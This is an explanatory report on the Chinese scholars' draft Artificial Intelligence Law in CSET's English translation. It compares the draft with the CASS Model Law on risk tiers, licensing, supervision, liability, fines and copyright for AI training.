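# The Chinese scholars' draft Artificial Intelligence Law in CSET's English translation

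## What CSET translated and what standing the text has

China governs artificial intelligence (AI) through separate sets of rules, for instance on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. In 2023 the State Council, the country's cabinet, announced that it would work towards a general AI law, and legal scholars began to publish their own drafts. Seven legal and technical experts led by Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, released theirs on 16 March 2024. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation that May as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

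The draft has 96 articles in nine chapters and is laid out like a finished statute. It opens with general principles, then covers industrial policy, users' rights, the duties of companies, supervision, special uses such as courts and medicine, international cooperation and liability. Definitions and exclusions come at the end, and the last article leaves the date of entry into force blank. The Chinese original appeared on the WeChat account of the Digital Rule of Law Institute, which belongs to East China University of Political Science and Law. The translation is dated 2 May 2024.

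Six of the seven drafters work at universities. Besides Zhang, they are Yang Jianjun (Northwest University of Political Science and Law), Zhao Jingwu (Beihang University), Han Xuzhi (East China University of Political Science and Law), Zheng Zhifeng (Southwest University of Political Science and Law) and Xu Xiaoben (Zhongnan University of Economics and Law). The seventh, Cheng Ying, is a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy. *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024), by the law firm Akin Gump, credits the text to "seven law schools", overlooking CAICT. None of the drafters is listed as coming from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), the state research body whose scholars lead a rival draft.

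### A suggestion to lawmakers

A scholars' draft (学者建议稿) is the full text of a law that academics propose to lawmakers. It is not binding, and no official body has to respond to it. Chinese scholars supply two or three such drafts before an important law passes, according to Global Times, a state newspaper that covered this draft's unveiling in Beijing.

The trade news service MLex reported a closer official link, writing in *Chinese experts produce proposal for law to balance AI development, security needs* (2024) that the experts worked "at the instigation of the government". Neither Global Times nor the drafters' own essays of May 2024 mention a commission, so MLex is the only source for this claim. The drafters do have ties to policymaking. Global Times reported that all seven institutions sent people with experience of legislative work, and Zhang sat on the United Nations' advisory body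 on AI. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the safety organisation Concordia AI, Zhang also co-chaired the policy and law group of an industry alliance, which held a seminar with CAICT in January 2024 on the risks of highly general AI. Even if the government did ask for the draft, the text would still need an official sponsor before it became a bill.

### From work plan to law

China's national legislature is the National People's Congress (NPC), and its permanent body, the NPC Standing Committee, passes most national laws. The NPC's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out the procedure, which normally runs as follows.

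1. **Planning.** The Standing Committee has five-year and annual legislative plans. The State Council has a yearly plan of its own and must coordinate it with them. Unplanned projects can also go ahead, as Wei (2022), in *Deconstructing the 2022 NPC*, points out.
2. **Drafting.** Much of this happens outside the legislature. The State Council's legislative affairs department, for example, organises the drafting of important laws on public administration.
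3. **Submission.** The State Council, the top court, the top prosecutor's office, an NPC special committee and a few other state bodies may submit a bill to the Standing Committee. So may any ten of its members acting together. Professors have no such right.
4. **Deliberation.** The Standing Committee generally considers a bill at three meetings. It publishes the draft for at least 30 days of public comment, unless its leadership decides otherwise. Where opinion is largely settled, two meetings or even one can be enough.
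5. **Vote and promulgation.** More than half of all Standing Committee members must vote in favour, and the president then signs the order that promulgates the law.

Contested bills take longer. The Standing Committee deliberated on the property law seven times before sending it to the full NPC, according to *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* by Wan (2026), who directs the NPC's library. If disagreement holds a bill up for two years, the committee's leadership may end deliberation on it.

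Scholars can contribute to legislation at several points. Those who write the legislative plans must seek opinions widely. Under Article 57 of the Legislation Law, experts may join the drafting of a specialised law, or official bodies may entrust the whole draft to them. Later, they can take part in expert meetings and the public comment period. For a text of 96 articles, the opportunities before submission matter most, because after that everyone works from an official draft.

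### The personal information draft of 2005

China's general privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection Law, also began with a scholars' draft. In 2003 the State Council's Informatization Office commissioned a CASS team led by Zhou Hanhua to work on the subject. The team studied other countries' privacy laws, finished its draft in 2005 and published its research in three volumes the next year. Zhou recounted this history in *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.

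Then the project stalled. Zhou Hanhua attributed this partly to a government reorganisation in 2008, which moved the work from the State Council's own office to a bureau inside a ministry, where it had less momentum. Zhou also said that the technologies that later made privacy a public grievance had barely arrived before about 2010. In the meantime China legislated piecemeal, with new crimes in 2009, a Standing Committee decision on online information in 2012 and consumer provisions in 2013. The first official draft of the full law came out in October 2020. The Standing Committee passed the law on 20 August 2021, and it took effect that November, according to China Briefing's *China's Personal Information Protection Law* (2021).

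By then little of the 2005 text was left. Webster and Zhou write in *Forum*, a DigiChina collection of expert comment, that technology and the surrounding law had changed so much that the old draft no longer fitted. This is only one case, but it is discouraging for the AI drafters because the 2005 team had a documented government commission. Zhou Hanhua, however, took part in both the 2005 draft and the later effort.

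### The other draft

English-language readers can easily confuse the translated draft with the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, or Model Law, which a CASS team under Zhou Hui first issued in August 2023. Both are unofficial and have "Artificial Intelligence Law" in their titles.

| | Translated draft | Model Law |
|---|---|---|
| Lead drafter | Zhang Linghan, China University of Political Science and Law | Zhou Hui, CASS |
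| First issued | 16 March 2024 | August 2023 |
| English translation | Etcetera Language Group; editor Ben Murphy | Organised by Concordia AI; Ben Murphy among the contributors |
| Published in English by | CSET, May 2024 | DigiChina, August 2023 (version 1.0) |

Murphy is CSET's translation manager, and the same name appears in the credits of DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), but a shared translator does not mean that the two translations are of the same text. The release dates also make the drafts easy to confuse. The CASS team released *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) on 16 April 2024, a month after Zhang's group published its draft and about two weeks before the date on CSET's translation. The journalist Yang (2025) reported in *智能向善的新解法* that version 3.0 followed on 29 March 2025.

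The two teams worked independently, according to Trivium China's *The potential impact of China's draft AI laws* (2024), but they were in contact. Six of the seven drafters and Zhou Hui contributed to *人工智能法* ("AI law"; Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of short essays in a Beihang University journal. In one of the essays, Zheng Zhifeng names both drafts and their authors. Only the Model Law has a negative list, a list of AI products and services that need a government permit, so checking for one is the quickest way to tell the drafts apart by content.

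### What the English wording does to the text

CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* sets out what seven experts thought a Chinese AI law should contain. The State Council had announced only a plan to draft such a law. CSET's web page introduces the document as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law" that has circulated among legal scholars, so a reader could fairly conclude that it was an early version of a law the government had proposed.

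The Chinese subtitle means a draft that scholars put forward as a suggestion. CSET's translation, "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", adds to the confusion because it sounds like an official text sent to academics for comment. Akin Gump's "scholar recommended" law and the "scholar suggestions draft" in Concordia AI's AI Safety in China are clearer translations.

The Chinese word 安全, which appears throughout the draft, can mean either "safety" or "security", and CSET's translator chose between them case by case, according to a note. English readers tend to take "security" to mean protection against attackers and "safety" to mean protection against accidents and harmful behaviour, but the "security risk assessment" in Article 42 has to cover bias, discrimination and ethics review. Counting the two English words to find out what the drafters cared about would therefore mostly measure the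 translator's choices.

The term 通用人工智能 is harder to translate because it can mean either "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which in English usually suggests a machine that matches human thinking, or "general-purpose AI". CSET prefers "general AI" in its note, because Article 94 defines the term as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that can be applied in multiple fields, without comparing it to humans. But the translation still uses "AGI" in Article 17, on state support for research, and in Article 77, which requires developers to ensure safety through "value alignment" (making a system's behaviour fit human values) and report regular assessments to the authorities. Under the Article 94 definition, Article 77 could arguably cover large general-purpose models that already exist.

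AGORA, an online database of AI laws and policies, also carries the translation. It uses the title *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), which is better than CSET's, and marks the law as proposed but not enacted. The wording of the two copies differs in places. Article 4 has the state assure "the safety" of AI in CSET's PDF, but "the safety and security" in AGORA's copy, which was collected in October 2024. Article 8 has a similar change. People who quote the draft in English should say which copy they used.

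### Who and what the draft covers

Article 94 defines developers as individuals and organisations that develop AI products and services, providers as those that provide them, and users as those that use them. These roles overlap, so a company that trains a model and sells access to it is both a developer and a provider. Users include organisations, such as a hospital that runs a diagnostic system, as well as consumers.

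The draft defines AI as technology that uses computers to simulate intelligent human behaviour for purposes such as prediction, recommendation, decision-making and content generation. Han Xuzhi explained in the essays by Yang and colleagues that the definition lists uses because referring only to simulating intelligence would have covered a lot of ordinary automation.

Under Article 2, the law would apply to developing, providing and using AI within the People's Republic. It would also apply to activities outside it that may affect China's national security or public interests, or the legitimate rights of people and organisations in China. "May affect" is a low threshold, and a foreign company could meet it without selling anything in China. According to CSET's notes, the Chinese term for "outside" covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as well as foreign countries.

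Article 95 excludes personal and family use, scientific research, and free and open-source AI from the draft's scope. The draft leaves military AI to separate rules from the Central Military Commission. Han defended the research exemption by arguing that, without it, university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality duties meant for companies with products. On open source, Han argued that those who give a model away can hardly control what others do with it.

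### What the drafters wanted

The drafters presented their text as friendlier to industry than the European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament had adopted that week. Cheng Ying told Global Times that the EU had followed a tradition of comprehensive and strict regulation, while the Chinese proposal would put special duties only on "key" AI, which CSET translates as "critical AI". Xu Xiaoben added that foreign companies would face no extra obligations beyond existing investment rules.

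In the journal essays, Zhang described China as a leading country that is still catching up, and argued that the law should lighten providers' duties and leave room for mistakes. Zhang also pointed out that ethics comes first among the draft's principles and that users' rights have their own chapter. The group did not agree on everything. Yang Jianjun saw safety as the precondition for AI's long-term development, while Zhao Jingwu and a colleague put innovation first and complained that academics often forget it.

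Some of the drafters also doubted that an enacted law would be as detailed as their draft. Cheng recommended broad provisions, with separate sector laws to settle matters such as road tests for self-driving cars and liability for medical AI. Zheng Zhifeng thought the eventual statute would probably be similarly broad and leave many questions open. By Cheng's and Zheng's reasoning, the draft's nine articles on special uses, from court decisions to social media bots, are among the parts least likely to appear in full in a national law.

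## Critical AI and the negative list: two ways to sort systems by risk

The translated draft gives every developer and provider some duties, such as a risk assessment before launch, and adds heavier ones for critical AI. A company can launch a risky system and take on the extra duties once the authorities designate it as critical. The Model Law instead uses a negative list, and a company whose product is on the list needs the government's permission before it starts work.

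### How a system becomes critical AI

Article 61 of the draft by Zhang and colleagues requires the state to grade AI by its importance to economic and social development, and by the harm it could do to national security, the public interest or the rights of people and organisations. The departments that oversee AI write the grading standards and adjust them as technology and its uses change. The draft does not fix the number of grades. The only level with duties of its own is critical AI, which Article 50 divides into four kinds:

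- AI in critical information infrastructure, meaning systems such as power or banking networks whose failure would do serious damage;
- AI with a significant impact on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity;
- foundation models (large models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks) that reach "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and scale of use;
- other cases that laws and administrative regulations prescribe.

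The entry on foundation models contains no numbers, so a developer could not tell from the draft whether a particular model counts. It is also unclear whether a model must be large on all three measures or only one. In the essays by Yang and colleagues, Zhang Linghan described these models as having reached a certain level of capability, which is a different test from size. A new, small model can outperform an older, larger one, and a size threshold would then cover the weaker of the two. Regulators could correct for this under Article 61, but only if they revised the standards often.

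Article 62 makes the authorities responsible for identifying critical AI and announcing the results. A provider that receives notice has seven working days to register on a national AI supervision platform. The authority then has 30 working days to record the registration or ask for more material. The draft contains no procedure for contesting a designation.

Most of the other duties in Articles 51 to 57 apply to developers as well as providers. They must set up a security management unit, name a person responsible for AI protection and publish that person's contact details. At least once a year they must assess the system's risks, either themselves or through an outside organisation, fix what they find and report to the authorities. They must disclose security risks to users and give them a workable way to supervise the system. They must also have an emergency plan, and may interrupt the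 system's operation when necessary. The authorities carry out random inspections and run emergency drills.

Companies register a critical AI system after it is designated, but other duties begin earlier. Article 42 requires a general risk assessment of all products and services before launch. Article 51 requires companies to plan and build security measures together with the critical system, so a company that expects designation would have to prepare during development, before any notice could arrive. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, describe a notification-based system in which compliance duties begin only after designation, which is right about registration but not about these earlier duties.

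The draft creates no new general licence for AI, but under Article 49 a company still needs a licence wherever another law or administrative regulation requires one. Zhang argued that concentrating duties on critical AI would ease the burden on everyone else, and Cheng Ying pointed out that most duties in the EU's AI Act also apply only to high-risk systems.

### The separate duty for general AI

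Article 77, on "value alignment", applies to developers of general AI whether or not the authorities have designated their systems as critical. It sets no interval for the safety assessments it requires, whereas critical AI must be assessed at least once a year. It also contains no test for when alignment has succeeded and no specific power to stop a system that fails. The developer of a large general-purpose model could have to submit reports under both Article 54 and Article 77.

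Version 1.0 of the Model Law has no alignment duty and addresses the same concern through human control. Providers of AI on the negative list must ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time while the system runs on its own.

### The permit in the Model Law

Article 24 of DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) prohibits anyone from researching, developing or providing a product or service on the negative list without a permit. In the expert comments Webster and Zhou published as *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, the writer Johanna Costigan called listed firms and services "off-limits", but the article does not ban this work outright, because a company that meets the conditions can do it.

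The applicant must be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It needs specialist staff for quality control, safety, human supervision and compliance. It also needs systems for managing quality, data security and ethics review, along with emergency procedures, suitable premises and sufficient funds. So a foreign company would have to apply through a Chinese entity headed by a Chinese citizen, and an individual researcher could not apply.

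The regulator makes a first check of the application within 10 working days. It must decide within 45 days of accepting the application, which it can extend by 10 days, and give written reasons for a refusal. Each permit has a fixed term and scope. If technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users change the risks, the holder must apply again. The application must include a security assessment report, which is hard to write for a system that the applicant is not yet allowed to develop.

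Under version 1.0, providers of anything not on the negative list must file with the authorities within 10 working days of launch. They submit the product's name, area of application and types of algorithm, along with a safety self-assessment, and the authority has 30 working days to issue a filing number. This is a heavier requirement for ordinary products than the translated draft imposes. The provider of a photo-editing app would have to file under version 1.0, but under the translated draft it would register only if another rule required it.

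Foundation models have their own duties in Article 43, on or off the list and whatever their size. Their developers must:

- manage security risks, and keep proper systems for managing models and data;
- write fair rules of use and not abuse a dominant market position;
- help the companies that build on the model to meet their own duties, and cut off those that seriously break the law;
- set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development, and publish a social responsibility report every year.

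Qiheng Chen, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, welcomed the duty to help downstream companies. Chen thought it would stop model developers from using contracts or claims of business secrecy to escape responsibility. But version 1.0 does not define "foundation model", so a university's small model could fall under the same article as the largest commercial one.

### What belongs on the list

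The Model Law leaves the contents of the list to the regulator. Article 23 gives two criteria: the importance of the AI to economic and social development, and the harm that would follow "if attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally acquired and utilized". The second criterion suits stolen data or a hacked power grid better than it suits a biased hiring tool, which can do harm while working as its developer intended. The translated draft's grading rule is broader because it refers to the harm AI may cause and does not mention attack or misuse.

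Jason Zhou of Concordia AI objected in the forum that the Model Law was "hazy" about how officials would draw up the list and how it would fit with the science ministry's ethics reviews. Whether the law struck the right balance would depend on what the list contained. Mingli Shi similarly warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology that the drafters wanted to protect from overregulation. Article 73 helps a little by requiring the regulator to publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect. Companies would then know in advance whether they needed a license, although legislators would have passed the law without knowing what would require one.

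Zhou Hui answered part of this in the essays by Yang and colleagues. Zhou's team preferred a list because unclear standards for grading risk would make it harder for companies to plan and raise their compliance costs. This is a fair criticism of the translated draft, under which a company might not learn that its product was critical until after launching it. A published list gives clearer notice, but someone still has to decide what goes on it, and Zhou's essay gives no further criteria for doing so.

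A third group of scholars, at Nanjing University, wrote its risk categories into the law itself. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), its April 2026 draft names healthcare, education, employment and finance among the high-risk fields. This gives lawmakers specific categories to debate, but makes those categories slower to change.

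The later versions of the Model Law kept the permit and lightened the filing duty. Version 1.0 already separated permits from registration, though Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) presented this as a feature of version 2.0. According to Zhou Hui, version 2.0 changed the rules for products off the list so that providers file only if their user numbers pass a certain threshold, and those who only do research and development do not file. This partly addresses Shi's concern about burdens but leaves the list as open as before.

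Version 3.0 (March 2025) kept the licensing system for high-risk applications, according to AI Safety in China (2025). The newsletter found few significant refinements on safety beyond new protection for whistleblowers who report serious risks or falsified security assessments. In *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues still describe their system as a licensing and registration system based on a negative list. Concordia AI's spring 2026 account of the rival drafts mentions no later version.

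### Who would supervise

The translated draft leaves supervision to existing departments of the State Council, each in its own field. A national coordination mechanism would guide them, but Article 58 does not name its members or its head. Version 1.0 of the Model Law creates a National AI Office as the main regulator. Version 2.0 keeps the principle of a single lead authority and adds an expert committee on ethics.

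Zhou Hui defended the single regulator by citing a Chinese saying, "nine dragons governing the water," which describes several agencies claiming authority over the same matter. Shi used the same saying in the forum but doubted that a new office would be enough. China's privacy law had made the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, responsible for coordination, yet supervision remained divided among the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police and others. Shi concluded that the new office would need explicit powers and that lawmakers would have to limit the powers of existing agencies.

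The Model Law meets the first condition. Under Articles 51 and 54, the regulator can write rules, investigate violations, summon companies and order them to suspend risky activities. It does not meet the second, because Article 12 requires other departments to cooperate according to their existing responsibilities, all of which they keep. Chen thought that the new regulator's authority could not be defined without first identifying which harms from AI existing laws could not handle.

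Shi's criticism applies at least as strongly to the translated draft, whose coordination mechanism resembles the arrangement that failed to unify privacy enforcement. The mechanism's advantage is that health officials would supervise medical AI and transport officials would supervise self-driving cars. Large general-purpose models, however, do not fit clearly within any one regulator's remit. Cheng Ying acknowledged this problem in the essays, citing a British government paper on it, and recommended leaving room for later institutional reform.

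### A hospital triage system

Suppose a Chinese company builds software that ranks emergency patients by urgency and sells it to a hospital. The company is both developer and provider, and the hospital is the user. Because a wrong ranking can lead to a patient's death, the system almost certainly counts as critical AI under Article 50. Under the Model Law, its classification depends on whether the regulator has put triage software on the negative list.

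| Stage | Translated draft | Model Law 1.0, triage on the list | Model Law 1.0, triage off the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | No new AI permit | Permit to develop | No permit |
| Before launch | Risk assessment, including bias | Permit to provide; security testing | Security testing |
| After launch | Registration within 7 working days of notice | Permit number shown on the product | Filing within 10 working days |
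| Routine checks | Risk assessment at least yearly | Audit at least every two years | Audit at least every two years |
| Extension to children | New assessment if the change is significant | New permit if the risks change | Updated filing if the filed details change |

The translated draft allows the hospital to use the software before any official has examined it, even while registration is pending, unless another law requires a licence. Article 72 still allows AI decisions in medicine only as a reference, so a nurse or doctor would have to make the final ranking. Under Article 35, a patient whose rights the system may significantly affect can ask the provider for an explanation and reject a decision made by AI alone. In a crowded emergency room, though, staff may have little time to question the software, and few patients would know to ask for an explanation.

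If triage is on the Model Law's list, the regulator examines the company before the software reaches a patient. This delays the launch by about two months, and the company may have to apply again when the hospital extends the software to children. If triage is off the list, the company launches first and files afterwards, or under version 2.0 might not file at all. A threshold based on user numbers would be a poor guide to the risk, because a tool used by a few dozen nurses could affect thousands of patients.

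### Free models above the threshold

Chen also complained that version 1.0 treated open-source models like any others. The creators of open-source models might be researchers who lack the means to meet continuing compliance duties, and these models put competitive pressure on dominant firms that keep their best systems closed. The two drafting teams responded to this concern very differently.

Article 95 of the translated draft exempts free and open-source AI from the law altogether. If a company trained a foundation model well above whatever threshold the regulators set, the model would be critical AI under Article 50. If the company charged for access, it would have to register the model, assess it every year and prepare an emergency plan. It would also have to meet the alignment duty in Article 77 if the model were general AI. None of these duties would apply if the company instead posted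 the model online for anyone to download at no charge.

Han Xuzhi's essay suggests a narrower reading, in which the law excludes only the *provision* of free open-source AI and might leave the company's duties as a developer in place. But Article 95 exempts the AI itself, and Zhang's essay describes the exemption in the same broad terms. Article 90 separately protects open-source foundation models from a rule on shared liability. That protection would be unnecessary for free models if they were already outside the law, but it could still serve open-source models that are not free.

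The draft defines neither "free" nor "open-source". A company might give away its model and also sell access to it on its own servers. On the most natural reading, the law would cover the paid service but not the download. It would also cover a second company that built a paid medical product on the free model, and that company might have to assess a model whose developer had no duty to give it information.

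Han's point that those who give models away lack control over later uses is a good reason not to require them to monitor users or cut off offenders, but it hardly excuses them from assessing a model before release, which they can do as well as any commercial developer. If anything, that assessment is more important because a published model cannot be recalled. Alibaba, a major developer of open models, argued in a 2025 report with a Chinese standards institute that open-source AI licences may need stricter limits on use than ordinary software licences. According to AI Safety in China, the two organisations wanted those limits to reflect a model's capabilities and risks.

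The exemption would cover a large and growing part of Chinese AI. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the 14th Five-Year Plan made open source part of national digital strategy and a 2025 action plan promoted open-source collaboration across borders. Drafters who wanted to help Chinese industry had strong reasons to protect open source.

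Version 1.0 of the Model Law would apply its foundation model duties to the same company, and would require a permit if the model were on the negative list. Its definition of a provider includes those who offer AI to the public without a commercial purpose. Version 2.0 allowed liability to be reduced or waived for providers of free and open-source AI under certain conditions, and version 3.0 added a definition of open-source AI. Both versions still cover open developers' models. Zhang's group could have excluded critical AI from its exemption, which would have spared the small contributors Chen had in mind and kept the largest models under supervision.

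## Liability, fines and copyright in the translated draft

CSET's introduction to the draft highlights its rules on liability for misused AI, training on copyrighted material and rights in AI-assisted work. Chinese judges have had to decide such disputes without an AI law. In September 2026, China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, issued *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* ("Opinions on trying AI disputes according to law"), 24 articles of guidance based on existing statutes. Several articles cover the same issues as the draft, and some of them differ from it.

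### Proving fault

Article 85 of the draft by Zhang and colleagues requires the provider of an ordinary AI system to compensate people the system harms if the provider failed in its duties under the law. The provider of critical AI must compensate people harmed by its system unless it can prove that it was not at fault.

Article 85 of the draft makes providers of critical AI prove that they were not at fault when their systems cause harm. Suppose two patients each take double the correct dose of a heart drug and suffer the same injury. The first relied on an ordinary translation app that misread the leaflet. On the usual rule that claimants prove their case, this patient must show that the provider broke a duty, for instance by skipping the risk assessment before launch. The second got the dose from hospital software that counts as critical AI. This patient must show that the software caused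 the overdose, and the provider must then prove that it was not at fault. If nobody finds out why either system went wrong, the second patient gets compensation, while the first gets nothing from the provider under Article 85.

The best argument for making providers of critical AI disprove fault is that they have the evidence. The draft requires companies to keep logs, and to store their risk assessments for at least three years, but no article gives an injured person the right to see them. The rule is harder to justify for large foundation models, which can count as critical because of their size alone. If a bad recipe caused harm, the provider of a large chatbot would have to disprove fault, but the provider of a small cooking app would not.

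Article 66 of the Model Law, in DigiChina's translation of version 1.0, applies one rule to all developers and providers, whether or not their products are on the negative list. A company that failed in its duties and harmed someone's personal rights must pay compensation unless it proves that it was not at fault. If courts read this as a general presumption of fault, it would be stricter than the translated draft on ordinary AI. Under a literal reading, however, the claimant must still show a breach, and the company then has a further defence that Article 85 does not give the provider of an ordinary system. Article 66 also allows courts to base compensation on what the company gained, which helps when a loss is hard to value.

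The Supreme People's Court chose a lighter rule than either draft. Under Article 3 of its Opinions, liability depends on fault unless a statute presumes fault or imposes liability without it. The court wanted to avoid excessive liability while the industry is young, according to People's Daily in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). In *规则转译*, the legal scholar Sun (2026) explained that physical products such as self-driving cars instead come under product liability, which depends on whether the product was defective. Today, both patients would generally have to prove fault unless a court treated the software as a defective product. If lawmakers enacted Article 85, its presumption would replace the court's default, because the Opinions defer to statutes on this point.

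Article 88 of the draft also keeps product liability claims available. If the provider is also the producer, the injured person may choose between the two kinds of claim. The draft does not explain how to tell an AI product from an AI service, so the translation app's user could not be sure of having that choice.

### Users, platforms and foundation models

Article 86 makes users liable for harm they cause through their own fault. Developers and providers are also liable if they broke their duties. For example, a doctor who overlooked an obvious error might share the cost with the company that sold the software.

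Article 87 adapts the "safe harbour" that Chinese law already gives internet platforms. If a user violates someone's rights with an AI service, the person harmed can send the provider a notice with preliminary evidence and their real identity. The provider must promptly forward the notice to the user and take measures such as blocking prompts or closing the account. A provider that acts too slowly is liable together with the user for the additional harm. A provider that knew or should have known about the violation and did nothing shares liability even without a notice.

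This rule applies only when a user did something wrong, so it does not cover a chatbot that invents a criminal record for someone in reply to an innocent question. Article 7 of the court's Opinions covers both situations. Once the victim gives notice, the provider must stop generating the content or pay for the damage. People's Court Daily, in *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), mentioned two well-known cases of such "AI hallucination", in which a model generates falsehoods presented as fact. The provider was not liable in the first case but was liable in the second, where the AI had fabricated criminal allegations.

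Article 47 of the draft requires providers to take measures against false and harmful output, so a victim could argue that the provider had breached this duty and sue under Article 85 without giving notice first. If the chatbot were critical AI, the provider would also have to disprove fault. The draft does not explain how these rules fit with the safe harbour, and companies would want that settled before relying on the safe harbour.

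Some Chinese lawyers think the safe harbour is too generous for generative AI. In *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), an article in the prosecutors' newspaper 检察日报, the law professor Pan Jingui argued that platforms escaped liability because they had little control over what people did with their technology. AI developers choose the training data, design the model and filter its output, so this reasoning does not easily apply to them. Still, a provider cannot check every answer in advance, and after receiving a notice it at least knows which ones to stop.

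Article 90 deals with companies that build on someone else's foundation model. If a lender uses a model to run an illegal loan service, the lender is liable. The model's provider shares the liability if it knew or should have known what the lender was doing and failed to act. The two must also have a contract that covers permitted uses, risks and liability.

Providers of open-source foundation models do not share this liability, even if they know about the abuse. That makes sense for a model that the lender has downloaded, since the provider can no longer withdraw it. It makes less sense if the provider runs the same open model on its own servers and could close the lender's account. The Opinions set a condition that Article 90 does not. According to the business reporter 安 (2026), in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, courts may excuse those who supply free open-source code modules if they have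 publicly explained what the code does and its security risks.

In serious circumstances, Article 89 lets victims claim punitive damages from anyone who knew of significant safety risks and failed to take the necessary measures. It sets no multiple or ceiling for these damages. The Opinions support punitive damages in a narrower case, for consumers defrauded by sellers who use AI to impersonate celebrities.

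### Fines and the compliance exemption

For most violations, the authorities would first warn the company, order it to correct the problem and confiscate any illegal income. They would fine the company if it refused to correct the problem or if the violation was serious. The two drafts are almost identical here, apart from the percentage.

| | Translated draft, Article 82 | Model Law 1.0, Article 61 |
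|---|---|---|
| Refusal to correct a violation | Up to RMB 1 million | Up to RMB 1 million |
| Serious violation | Up to RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover | Up to RMB 50 million or 4% of the previous year's revenue |
| Percentage limit for a firm with a turnover of RMB 10 billion | RMB 500 million | RMB 400 million |
| Managers and staff directly responsible, in serious cases | RMB 100,000 to 1 million, and a possible ban from senior posts | RMB 100,000 to 1 million |

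Article 82 does not specify whether the higher or the lower of its two limits applies, RMB 50 million or 5% of turnover. For a firm with a turnover of RMB 10 billion, the maximum fine could be RMB 50 million or RMB 500 million (about $69 million at the exchange rate in CSET's translation). The two limits are equal at a turnover of RMB 1 billion, and below that the fixed sum is higher. Article 83 requires the authorities to consider a company's size, turnover and market share, which suggests that the drafters wanted large firms to pay more. It is also unclear what counts as "serious", whether "turnover" means sales in China or worldwide, and whether it includes the rest of a corporate group.

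Article 93 allows the authorities to reduce or waive these penalties for a company that has a working risk compliance system, cooperates with the investigation, corrects the violation and accepts its punishment. Developers and providers that admit guilt can receive similar reductions in criminal penalties. These reductions do not affect compensation, so an injured patient could still sue.

The exemption in Article 93 gives companies a reason to spend money on compliance before anything goes wrong, and to report honestly afterwards. But a large firm could produce convincing paperwork that a small firm with a safer product cannot afford. Article 93 does not require a test of whether a compliance system works, or an independent check. Article 69 of the Model Law requires an evaluation, but is more generous to companies that pass, because the authorities must then treat the violation as minor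 and exempt it from punishment.

### Training on copyrighted work

Article 24 would let developers train models on other people's copyrighted data without permission or payment, if the use meets three conditions:

- it differs from the data's original purpose or function;
- it does not affect the normal use of the data;
- it does not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate rights and interests.

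The developer must also mark the data's source conspicuously. The article does not specify how to do this for a model trained on millions of pictures, or whether a developer that fails to do it loses the exemption.

The second and third conditions closely follow China's existing Copyright Law. The first resembles "transformative use" in American law, the use of a work for a new purpose. *Exploring Legal Pathways for Fair Use of Copyright for AI Data Training* (2024) argued that a fair use exception was the best way to deal with training, but warned against importing the American test directly because of its theoretical and practical flaws.

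CSET's introduction says that the draft allows training on copyrighted material "in most cases". That is reasonable for a spam filter trained on newspaper articles, because the filter doesn't substitute for the newspaper. It is much harder to justify for an image generator that is trained on living illustrators' work and then competes with them for commissions.

The developer would argue that illustrators draw pictures for people to look at, while the model only extracts patterns from them. But if the developer sells illustrations made by the model, a judge might find that the purpose is the same. Article 24 does not specify whether to judge purpose by the training or by the finished product. Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin (2025), in *從技術本位到利益平衡*, favoured considering the product's final purpose and the developer's safeguards against infringing output, because a purely technical view of training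 neglects creators' interests.

On the other two conditions, the developer could argue that the illustrators can still sell their existing pictures, and that a human who learned their style would also compete with them. The illustrators could reply that they might have sold licences for training, and that a machine can replace far more commissions than one human rival could. A generator designed to imitate particular artists would probably fail the test, while one trained on a broad range of pictures would have a better chance of passing. Li (2024), in *机器学习的版权规则*, proposed a similar distinction, under which developers would need permission to imitate individual authors but could learn from human expression in general unless rights holders opted out.

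Article 24 has no opt-out. 检察日报 reported that some Chinese books now carry a notice forbidding their use in AI training, but a developer that met the three conditions could still train on them. The court's Opinions give people more say over their personal information. They generally permit training on lawfully public information within reasonable limits, unless the person has expressly refused.

The Opinions do not settle how to treat training on copyrighted works. According to 安, supporters of an exception compared training to human learning and argued that finding and paying many scattered rights holders would be too expensive. Opponents replied that models sometimes reproduce their training data or compete with it, that commercial and non-commercial training should be treated differently, and that current copyright rules leave no room for an exception. Article 24 would resolve the last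 objection, but courts would still have to decide what harm is unreasonable.

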